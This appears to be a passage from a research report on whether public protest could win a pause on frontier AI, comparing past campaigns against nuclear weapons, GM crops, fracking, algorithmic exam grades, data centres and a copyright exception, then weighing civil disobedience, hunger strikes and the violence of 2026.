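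The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Maar argues in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that many politicians used the campaign's popularity to win votes and then weakened the resolution. President Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze throughout. He won re-election in 1984 against a party that had promised one, and he never negotiated a freeze with the Soviet Union.

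#### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

The White House noticed the campaign and at first responded mainly with publicity. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other departments formed a group to oppose the freeze. One White House aide suggested using the word "freeze" for the administration's own proposals, to win over part of the movement.

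In April 1982, a month after two senators announced the freeze resolution, Reagan also began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The wider campaign could have prompted this change in language, but the New York march could not have, because it took place two months later.

The best evidence that protest influenced Reagan's thinking on nuclear weapons comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, his secretary of state. In autumn 1983 Reagan told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Shultz thought this a terrible idea and had little reason to invent the remark. But the American campaign was only one source of pressure, because Western Europeans were also holding large protests that autumn against new American missiles. No comparable private remark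 is known about protest and the AI summits.

Reagan had already proposed a "zero option" for those missiles in November 1981, offering not to deploy them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. According to History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The administration wanted to undercut the protests, and most observers at the time thought the proposal was meant to produce a stalemate. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, agreed to it, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to destroy these weapons.

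Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to protest. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, emphasise Reagan's own long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar thinks they neglect domestic politics. Soviet and American scientists also had their own contacts with each other, as three of them recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Wittner credits the movement with some influence on Gorbachev, because he often met its leaders and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. But Gorbachev said this to an American newspaper and had good reason to flatter the Western public.

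Harrison estimates that protest made Reagan's change of direction 20 to 40 percentage points more likely and the later treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. The estimate for the treaties seems reasonable. The estimate for Reagan looks about right for his policy but too low for his language, given how closely his staff followed the campaign. Meyer, a political scientist, describes the results of anti-nuclear activism more generally as "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort.

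Wittner says that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s because both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union was collapsing by then, which would have slowed the arms race anyway. The gains have also eroded, as the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026. An article from the University of Notre Dame (2025) praises the freeze campaign and calls for new movements to stop governments rebuilding and expanding their arsenals.

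### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners wanted governments to keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of fields and shops. They had questioned the technology's safety since the 1980s, when few people had heard of it. Public opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France between 1996 and 1999, according to Harrison's *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, which is based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians.

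Harrison attributes the timing partly to three events. In March 1996 a crisis over mad cow disease began, and GM crops started to arrive in Europe. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. These events made people more suspicious of food companies and genetic science, and newspapers became more hostile, although none of the events showed that GM food was dangerous.

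The protests against genetically modified (GM) crops were small, and Harrison found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, while others blocked ships or destroyed experimental crops. Some destroyed crops secretly at night, which suggests they wanted to make trials too expensive to run rather than to get into the news. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

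Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified (GM) ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, did so in March 1998, and the other large European chains followed by spring 1999. They lost little, because GM food was barely cheaper and offered shoppers no other obvious benefit. But several governments had started banning GM crops in 1997, so the supermarkets strengthened an existing trend.

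In June 1999 five EU governments said they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops. Each approval needed the support of a large majority of governments, so a minority could stop it. The EU approved no more until May 2004. People call this a de facto moratorium because the EU never formally announced a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about it to the World Trade Organization in 2003.

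Protest was one of several causes of the moratorium. Green parties were also in government in some countries, and many voters already disliked GM food before the campaigns expanded. Harrison estimates that protests made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The estimate is the best researched of Harrison's figures and is plausible because campaigners were active at each stage, in the press, the supermarkets and national politics.

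American campaigners faced a more centralised system, in which federal agencies made the main decisions and no group of states could block an approval for the whole country. Biotechnology companies also spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Harrison doubts that greater caution among Europeans explains the contrast, because American rules were stricter than European ones on various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

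The moratorium's effects lasted after it ended. In 2018 farmers grew GM crops on more than 70 million hectares in the United States but on only about 0.1 million in Europe. Companies continued to develop the crops elsewhere, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya. The campaign kept GM farming largely out of one region, but a pause on frontier AI has to stop the development itself, because a dangerous model could affect people far from where a company trained it.

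### Fracking in England

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release gas or oil. Opponents in England wanted councils to refuse permission for particular wells and the government to ban fracking. Most lived near the sites, and they worried about water, lorries and earthquakes as well as climate change.

The earthquakes came first, in spring 2011, when fracking by the company Cuadrilla caused two small ones near Blackpool, in north-west England, the larger of magnitude 2.3. The government stopped fracking for over a year, then allowed it again on condition that companies paused whenever they caused a tremor above magnitude 0.5. Most people cannot feel a tremor that small, and the companies later asked ministers to raise the limit.

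About 1,000 people joined the busiest anti-fracking protests at Balcombe, a village in the south of England, in summer 2013. Lancashire's county council refused Cuadrilla permission to frack at Preston New Road in June 2015, but the national government overruled the council 16 months later. Protesters then demonstrated at the roadside for more than two years, sometimes climbing onto lorries or chaining themselves together to block the entrance. Cuadrilla did not start fracking there until October 2018. In August 2019 its fracking caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, which shook houses.

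On 2 November 2019 the government announced a moratorium on fracking in England. It relied on a report in which the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, concluded that nobody could accurately predict how strong the earthquakes caused by fracking would be. The announcement also came less than six weeks before a general election in which the main opposition parties were promising a ban.

The earthquake is the obvious cause of the decision, but protesters and the council had helped to delay the industry. By 2019 companies had fracked just three wells and sold no gas from them, so ministers had little to lose by stopping fracking. Public hostility probably also made ministers less willing to relax the 0.5 limit. In the government's regular survey, support for fracking fell from roughly a quarter of people in 2013 to about one in eight in 2019.

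Scotland's government announced a moratorium in January 2015 without an earthquake from fracking, so an earthquake was not essential where a governing party was sympathetic. The British government, which supported fracking until 2019, probably needed a shock of that kind. In this report's judgement, there is about a one in three chance that the British government would not have imposed its moratorium in 2019 without the protests.

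Liz Truss lifted the fracking moratorium as prime minister in September 2022. Many of her own MPs objected, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it the next month. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to ban fracking permanently. By then opposition to fracking had lasted through several changes of prime minister, which is better evidence of a durable change than the original announcement.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

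The successes had several conditions in common, though not all to the same degree. The freeze and frontier AI meet few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Fracking in England | Nuclear freeze | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible local harm | Feared at known sites | Feared, not shown | Earthquakes | No | Little so far |
| Permission that officials could refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
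| Companies with alternatives | Yes | Yes | Few for drillers | No | Few |
| Weak economic stakes | In some countries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One government or bloc could act alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only for a short pause |

#### Visible local harm

People near the Preston New Road fracking site felt their houses shake, but nobody can see or feel a frontier model being trained. The harm PauseAI fears most would also come later and affect everyone. Data centres do affect people nearby, but residents who object to the noise or water use may be happy for a company to train its models somewhere else.

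GM food is a more hopeful case for AI campaigners because it became unpopular without a proven disaster. Harrison thinks a symbolic event rather than a deadly one, such as a strike by safety researchers, could work in the same way for AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 fits this description quite well. It brought PauseAI a surge of supporters, but the British government still declined to legislate.

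#### Permission that officials could refuse

Reactors needed licences, GM crops needed EU approval and wells needed planning permission. Campaigners could therefore win by persuading officials to withhold approval, which is easier than persuading them to write a new law. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model. PauseAI wants an international agency to issue such licences, so it has to persuade governments to create the licensing system before it can ask anyone to refuse a licence.

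Kolb's finding about first reactors is also relevant to AI. Denmark and Ireland could give up nuclear power with little loss because they had not built any power plants. Britain is in a similar position, since its AI minister says the country lacks the data centres to train superintelligence. That might make a British ban politically possible, but it also means the ban would stop very little. The United States, where a ban would matter most, already has the companies, data centres and investors.

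#### Companies with alternatives

Supermarkets could sell ordinary tomato paste instead, and electricity companies could burn coal. The availability of alternatives also helped in the case of ozone-damaging chemicals, which PauseAI often cites. By the late 1980s DuPont, a leading producer, expected to make money from substitutes and supported the treaty to phase out the old chemicals.

Under a pause, AI companies could sell narrow systems or continue to offer the models they already have. This is a real alternative for customers, who would keep what they use today, but it is much less attractive to the companies, whose investors have paid for more powerful models. Harrison adds that a boycott would be difficult because AI is part of so many products and companies give much of it away.

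#### Weak economic stakes

Harrison argues that strong economic interests do not always win. In 2010 German energy companies stood to gain around €73 billion from running their reactors for longer, and the government took most of this away within a year. This is good evidence that protest can sometimes defeat commercial interests. But Germany could replace the electricity, and France posed no military threat to it by keeping its own reactors. A government that paused AI would worry about both its economy and its security.

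In 2023 Harrison thought AI companies were probably lobbying no harder than the biotechnology industry had in the 1990s, but warned that lobbying might soon increase. OpenAI was then worth around $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. Both are now worth many times as much, so this reason for optimism has largely gone.

#### Acting alone

The proposed nuclear freeze inspired a huge march, won referendums and had the support of most Americans, yet the US government never adopted it. One reason is that it needed the Soviet Union to agree and keep its word. PauseAI faces the same problem, because a pause would need both the United States and China to agree and keep their word.

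The ozone treaty was international too, but the United States would have gained by phasing out the chemicals even if no other country had. Harrison cites estimates of $3.5 trillion in benefits to the country, mostly from avoided skin cancer, against $21 billion in costs. If governments came to believe that their own frontier models endangered their citizens, a pause would resemble this treaty more than the freeze. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by convincing the American and Chinese governments of the danger than by putting either under pressure from voters.

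#### Allies in government

In Kolb's study, divisions among politicians mattered more than large protests. Green ministers helped the campaign against GM crops, and in Ireland and Spain policy changed when a major party that could form a government turned against nuclear power. In 2023 Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause in AI development. British campaigners have since won over dozens of MPs and peers, but most are backbenchers or former ministers.

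### Are these cases misleading because they are famous?

Harrison's shorter article is open to the usual objection that researchers favour famous victories. Harrison looked for technologies that had been restrained and where protest might have helped. The article describes the German victory over nuclear power but not the French defeat. It also leaves out less prominent failures, such as the British campaigns against mobile phone masts, which did not stop the masts from spreading across the country.

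The objection matters less for Harrison's own question. Mustafa Suleyman had argued that societies almost never manage to refuse a powerful technology. A few real counterexamples weaken that claim even if they were hand-picked, but they can't be used to estimate the next campaign's chance of success.

Kolb partly remedies this by including failures. Of the 18 movements, those in Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and Japan failed, those in Finland and Sweden had limited success, and the other 11 did better. This is a surprisingly good record, but it concerns a single technology that became much less profitable during the protests. Kolb also left out eight countries for lack of good studies in English. They include South Korea, which built many reactors, and New Zealand, which built none, so it is unclear whether the omission makes protest look more or less effective.

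The choice of countries can change the explanation for protest outcomes as well as the success rate. Most earlier comparisons relied on some or all of the four countries Kitschelt studied. When Kolb added less famous cases, the openness of a country's institutions was no longer significantly related to the outcome. The relationship was significant only after Kolb removed the four countries where campaigners were trying to stop the first reactor.

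The conditions for success could be misleading in the same way, because failed campaigns may have met them too. British opponents of nuclear power failed even though they had known sites to protest at, ministers could refuse permission to build, and the country had plenty of coal.

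## When has public pressure over AI changed an official decision?

Public pressure has changed several official decisions about algorithms and AI, but the successful campaigns wanted much less than a pause. English students got back the grades their teachers had given them, American towns refused data centres, and British musicians and writers helped make the government abandon its preferred change to copyright law. These campaigns mostly asked officials to keep or restore an existing arrangement, and they had help from courts, votes or powerful allies.

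### The exam grades of August 2020

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing. Williamson told the regulator to standardise grades suggested by teachers, without letting results rise much above the previous year's. In a statement to MPs that September, Ofqual (2020) said that some teachers grade far more generously than others, and that 89% of respondents to its consultation had supported the aims of its statistical approach.

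Teachers gave each pupil a grade in each subject and ranked the pupils from best to worst. In larger classes Ofqual used only the ranking. Its formula for the share of pupils at a school who should get a particular grade was roughly

share in 2020 = share in recent years + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *q* is the share that this year's pupils would be expected to get based on their earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record.

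Suppose 50 pupils take a subject at a school where 10% usually get an A. This year's pupils did better in their earlier exams, so *q* is 14% and *p* is 10%, and all of them have results on record. The formula gives 10 + (14 − 10) = 14%, or seven pupils. If the teachers had suggested an A for twelve, the pupils ranked eighth to twelfth would get a B regardless of their own work.

The formula used ordinary statistics rather than machine learning. It could not handle very small classes, so Ofqual kept teachers' grades for them. This benefited private schools, which have more small classes. Ofqual knew about this and could not find a solution, but thought that standardisation still reduced private schools' advantage overall. It also knew that the method could give too low a grade to a bright pupil at a school with poor past results. It estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades and relied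 on appeals to correct them.

Research Professional News' *Secretary of state says appeal system would have been overwhelmed* reports that about 40% of students received lower A-level results than their teachers had suggested, and that students from disadvantaged areas did particularly badly. Ofqual denied that the method was biased and said the attainment gap had not widened. Both accounts could be right if teachers in disadvantaged areas had suggested more generous grades than teachers elsewhere.

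#### From results day to reversal

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August, after lowering about 125,000 of them by a similar method. Pupils protested in Glasgow, and on 11 August the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades. That evening, two days before the English results came out, Williamson made his first concession, promising students in England that they could use their mock exam results to appeal.

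English students got their A-level results on 13 August, and Ofqual did not publish the details of its model until then. Robert Halfon, the Conservative MP who chaired the Education Committee, pointed out that the committee had warned of unfairness in July and asked to see the model immediately. Over the next few days, students protested at Downing Street and the education department.

On Saturday at 3pm, Ofqual published rules for mock-exam appeals, with the agreement of Williamson's office. According to the education magazine Tes, Ofqual's chairman, Roger Taylor, told MPs that by 8pm Williamson had demanded that Ofqual withdraw them. UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020) records that on Monday, four days after results day, the government backed down and said that students would receive their teachers' grades. The decision also covered GCSEs, the exams taken at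 16, whose results were due that Thursday.

#### How much did the student protests matter?

The protests came before the reversal, took place outside the relevant buildings, and demanded exactly what the government then granted. But several other pressures could also explain the reversal. Conservative MPs were hearing from angry parents and complained in public. Foxglove, a non-profit that takes legal action over technology, was supporting a student who threatened to sue. Williamson gave MPs a more practical reason, saying that the appeals system would have been overwhelmed.

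The Scottish reversal was probably the most important of these pressures. It showed that a government could restore teachers' grades at once, and left English students competing for university places against Scots with more generous results. Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned similar models. Since all four governments changed their decisions within a fortnight, the crowds in London were probably not necessary for the reversal in England.

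If everything else had happened without the street protests, the English grades would have had perhaps a one in ten chance of standing. If students and parents had quietly accepted the results, the grades would almost certainly have stood, because Ofqual still thought the approach "sound in principle" three weeks later. Messages between Downing Street and Williamson's office from that weekend could show which pressure ministers feared most.

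### Data centres in the United States

Americans who oppose data centres usually start with one proposed building, attending planning meetings, collecting signatures and suing. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research project that tracks the opposition, found active groups in 49 states. It counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

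These totals mix cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may still open. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a narrower count by the company Relae, which found that community opposition stopped 16 projects between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and used zoning bans to stop four. Developers withdrew the other five.

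The eleven official decisions are better evidence of influence than the five withdrawals, because a developer may have several reasons to withdraw. In February, Clark and Halsey (2026) argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that old power grids and slow grid connections threatened the building boom far more than local opposition did. They wrote before most of the year's campaigns, so the balance may have shifted since.

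#### The vote of 3 November 2026

Some opponents of data centres could vote on the rules themselves instead of having to persuade officials. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, gives thirteen states, presumably because she counted different measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

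Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that some towns there banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in all rejected data centre development. That figure probably exaggerates national opposition, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures where opposition is already strong. But opposition extends beyond those towns. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a national survey in March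 in which 71% opposed a local AI data centre, including 48% who strongly opposed one.

#### From towns to states

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had said municipalities should decide about data centres, but in June 2026 the state legislature approved a broad moratorium. On 14 July, while running for re-election, she ordered a pause of up to a year on environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

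Her order applied to projects needing more than 50 megawatts and did not go as far as the legislature's bill. It looks like a concession meant to avoid having to sign or veto that bill. The pressure continued, and in early December a bill with strict new rules was on its way to her desk, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt one redevelopment project. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, and the incoming governor of Georgia have both called for a pause in construction.

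Politicians seem to believe that data centres can lose them votes. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that candidates in several states blamed their defeats on their support for unpopular projects. Defeated candidates are not reliable judges of why they lost, and the same group's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections. But a governor who fears losing votes may act before anyone knows whether the fear is justified.

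#### Are the opponents worried about AI?

Most opponents give local reasons. When Gallup asked them to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share worried about bills and other costs.

According to the blogger Masley, between 14% and 27% of the data centre opponents polled by Gallup mentioned AI, depending on how far two of Gallup's categories overlap. Masley also points out that opposition to data centres rose sharply between polls in August 2025 and May 2026, while the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out. Masley worries about advanced AI and would have liked the opposition to be about that, but also admits that attributing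 it to local concerns is convenient for someone who often defends data centres against exaggerated claims.

An experiment at the University of Virginia points the other way. Researchers randomly assigned people to answer questions about a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own merits, but used the data centre to judge the whole AI industry.

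Both findings could be true. People may object to a data centre's noise and water use, yet tolerate the same nuisance from a warehouse because they value what it provides. Asking people for their reasons reveals their objections to the nuisance better than it reveals how much they value what a building provides. A survey could test this by describing identical data centres, with the same demand for water and power, and telling some respondents that the computers would run AI and others that they would store hospital records.

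Even if dislike of AI explains much of the opposition, people may object to job losses or to the companies rather than fear extinction. The ballots never mentioned a pause, so they do not show support for one.

### The British campaign over copyright

In a public consultation in December 2024, the British government proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. Under existing law, a company that copies such work in Britain for commercial training generally needs permission. Ministers wanted to attract AI developers, and the exception was their preferred option.

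Musicians, writers, film-makers and newspapers objected that the proposal would make them police the use of their own work. When the consultation closed in February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of silent recordings, and national newspapers carried the same protest on their front pages. Paul McCartney and Elton John also spoke out. Street protest played a small part. About 100 authors gathered at Meta's London office that April, but mainly to protest against the company's use of pirated books.

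The government's consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Of the people who answered through its online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's option. Like an online petition, the consultation attracted people who already cared about the issue, so these figures are not estimates of public opinion, but they did show ministers that the option had very little support among those who responded.

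The campaigners also had allies in Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. Peers backed versions of it several times, once by 272 votes to 125, but the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove them. The bill became law in June 2025 without the disclosure requirement. The government instead promised the campaigners an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

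When the report came out in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The government had not replaced the old law by late September, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave copyright as one reason Britain did not need an AI bill. The exception has lost the government's backing, but ministers could still revive it, and creators do not have the transparency law they wanted.

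The campaign was probably necessary for this retreat (about a two-in-three chance). The main rival explanation is that the proposal also had little support in the AI industry. Google and OpenAI wanted a broader exception, and nobody had a reliable technical system for opting out. A new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, took over in September 2025 and could drop the plan more easily than the minister who had proposed it.

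The victory may matter less than it seems, because a developer can avoid much of British copyright law by training abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the picture agency Getty Images' claim against the AI company Stability AI. Getty had already dropped its main complaint about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

### How does a pause compare with these demands?

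| | Exam grades | Data centres | Copyright exception | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed, and when? | Particular students, at once | Residents, during building and use | Creators, some already | Potentially everyone, at an unknown time |
| Can one authority grant the demand? | Yes | Yes, for each site | Yes, within Britain | Only for a short national pause |
| Cost of granting it | Higher grades, crowded universities | Lost jobs and tax revenue | Developers may train abroad | Potentially very large |
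| Organised constituency | Students, parents and schools nationwide | Groups in 49 states | An industry with about 2.4 million jobs | Tens of thousands of sign-ups in Britain, but far fewer marchers |
| Courts or votes | Appeals and a threatened lawsuit | Planning hearings, lawsuits and ballots | Copyright claims and votes in the Lords | Elections, with no major party in favour |

Exam students could prove their loss by showing two grades. Unlike them and the residents near a noisy data centre, PauseAI has to convince officials that a forecast is right. Even a minister who accepts its forecast may expect the harm to come under a later government.

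The cost of a data centre ban depends on how many places adopt one. A town that refuses a data centre loses some jobs and tax revenue, but the country loses little because the company can build elsewhere. If every large state refused, the AI industry would run short of computing power. Local opponents can therefore win at a much lower economic cost than campaigners for a national moratorium could. New York, for example, is a small market. Together with New Jersey, it had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

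The copyright campaign is the most useful of the three cases for judging which demands governments will grant, because the same people, with the same famous supporters, made two demands of the same government. They got the government to back away from changing the law, which only meant leaving existing rules in place. Their other demand, a new duty to disclose training data, failed. It would have imposed work on companies that ministers wanted to attract. A pause would impose far more on those companies and would also need a new law.

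Access to votes also matters. Many Ohio residents could put a binding rule on the ballot by collecting signatures. British campaigners have no such power over national law, and no local vote could create an international treaty, so PauseAI's thousand marchers in November 2026 had to ask the government to act.

This comparison cannot show which of the five differences matters most. The three narrow campaigns had roughly the same favourable conditions, and the pause has nearly the opposite ones, so any of the differences could explain the results, or all of them together. The three are also all cases in which officials changed course, which makes the favourable conditions look more reliable than they are.

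Those conditions do not guarantee success. In Memphis, Black-led community groups opposed pollution from a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The harm was local and immediate, and the groups could appeal to a local authority, but the county health department still approved a permit for the site's gas turbines in July 2025.

Data centres may eventually provide better evidence because so many communities are making similar decisions. Researchers could compare how many projects went ahead in towns where a petition narrowly qualified for the ballot and in towns where one narrowly failed to. A clear difference would show what a direct vote adds to local opposition. It would be much weaker evidence about a pause, which, unlike a town's refusal of a data centre, would need China's agreement.

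## Do disruption, extinction warnings and broad alliances help or hurt?

People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether to break the law, whether to talk about human extinction and which groups to march with. Disruption tends to make a group less popular but can help more moderate groups in the same movement, whereas violence is likely to hurt the whole movement. Warnings of extinction probably help recruitment, especially when they come from people inside AI companies. Alliances bring bigger crowds but make it harder for politicians to tell what the protesters want.

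### Blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI does not let its members break the law, whereas Stop AI's members break it deliberately and have chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices and refused to leave. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026. She may be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Four days earlier, about 13 students had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

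*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that warnings from researchers and campaigners keep getting "a shrug of the shoulders". Direct action, in this argument, then targets the places where the harm comes from. Some activists add that a government loses nothing by ignoring a polite movement, because the movement will stay polite. But if a rougher group is competing for the same recruits, they argue, refusing the polite group's demands strengthens the rougher one.

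The main objection to a blockade is that it affects everyone who works on AI safety, most of whom had no say in it. It could turn AI engineers against safety work or give the public a distorted idea of the problem. Even if nearly everyone who considers a blockade decides against it, the few who misjudge the consequences can go ahead alone.

A hunger strike is lawful and harms only the striker. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder, fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. A short PauseAI protest had frustrated Trazzi, and he wanted to do something harder to ignore, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too.

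Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He said a close colleague of Hassabis passed on Trazzi's letter. Hassabis therefore probably received it, but the strike ended without the promise Trazzi had sought.

Elliot Callender, aged 22, asked for much more than Trazzi. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender stopped eating outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was still there on the tenth day. Callender's first demand was that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening Outside of Anthropic's* (Davis, 2026) adds that Callender wanted the company to stop training and developing AI and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Trazzi's request had a better chance because it would have cost Google almost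 nothing, whereas meeting all of Callender's demands would soon have left Anthropic with little revenue.

Fasting is an extreme display of commitment. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, displays of commitment had no clear effect on politicians, but the experiment did not test anything as drastic as a hunger strike, and these strikers were trying to influence companies rather than politicians.

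Pho also describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone who is certain of the danger should choose whatever is most likely to reduce it, and that could be writing to an MP. A sceptic might take the gap as a sign that advocates don't really expect extinction, but that assumes drastic measures work.

### The crisis at Stop AI and the violence of 2026

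Late in 2025, one of Stop AI's leaders accused its co-founder Sam Kirchner of punching him in a disagreement about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. The group feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI also reported its own co-founder, which showed that it took non-violence seriously. But news outlets still linked AI safety activists with a threat to an AI company.

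On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that a Texas man had been charged with attempted murder and attempted arson and had pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that called for AI executives and investors to be killed. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and nobody was hurt. The reporters also found records of several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

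In its mid-2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI listed an association with violence among the main ways its movement could fail. It thought the damage would be catastrophic unless it reacted quickly, and promised to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocated violence and refuse to work with them. PauseAI can enforce this among people who use its name, but it can't control a stranger who hears that AI companies may kill everyone and concludes that violence is self-defence. Hinton and the heads of the companies have given similar warnings, so this risk would remain even if PauseAI stopped giving them. But campaigners have good reason to explain, whenever they describe the danger from AI, why violence is wrong and would not stop that danger.

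### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Researchers call the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. Extreme tactics fairly clearly reduce support for the groups that use them. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had people read about protesters whose tactics were either moderate or extreme. An invented animal rights group, for example, marched peacefully in one version and broke into an animal-testing facility in others. People supported the protesters less when their tactics were more extreme. The researchers called this the activist's dilemma because extreme tactics also attract more attention.

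Radical tactics can increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with varying descriptions of a second group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

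By this reasoning, Stop AI could help PauseAI by chaining doors shut, but not by demanding a permanent ban instead of a pause.

Markus Ostarek, Cathy Rogers and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

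This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because there was no comparison group that the protests had not reached. The annual United Nations climate summit opened that week, which could have made people warmer towards environmental groups in general. Several of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is sympathetic to it. Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank can help by making an issue more prominent, but that violence can "bring the whole movement down".

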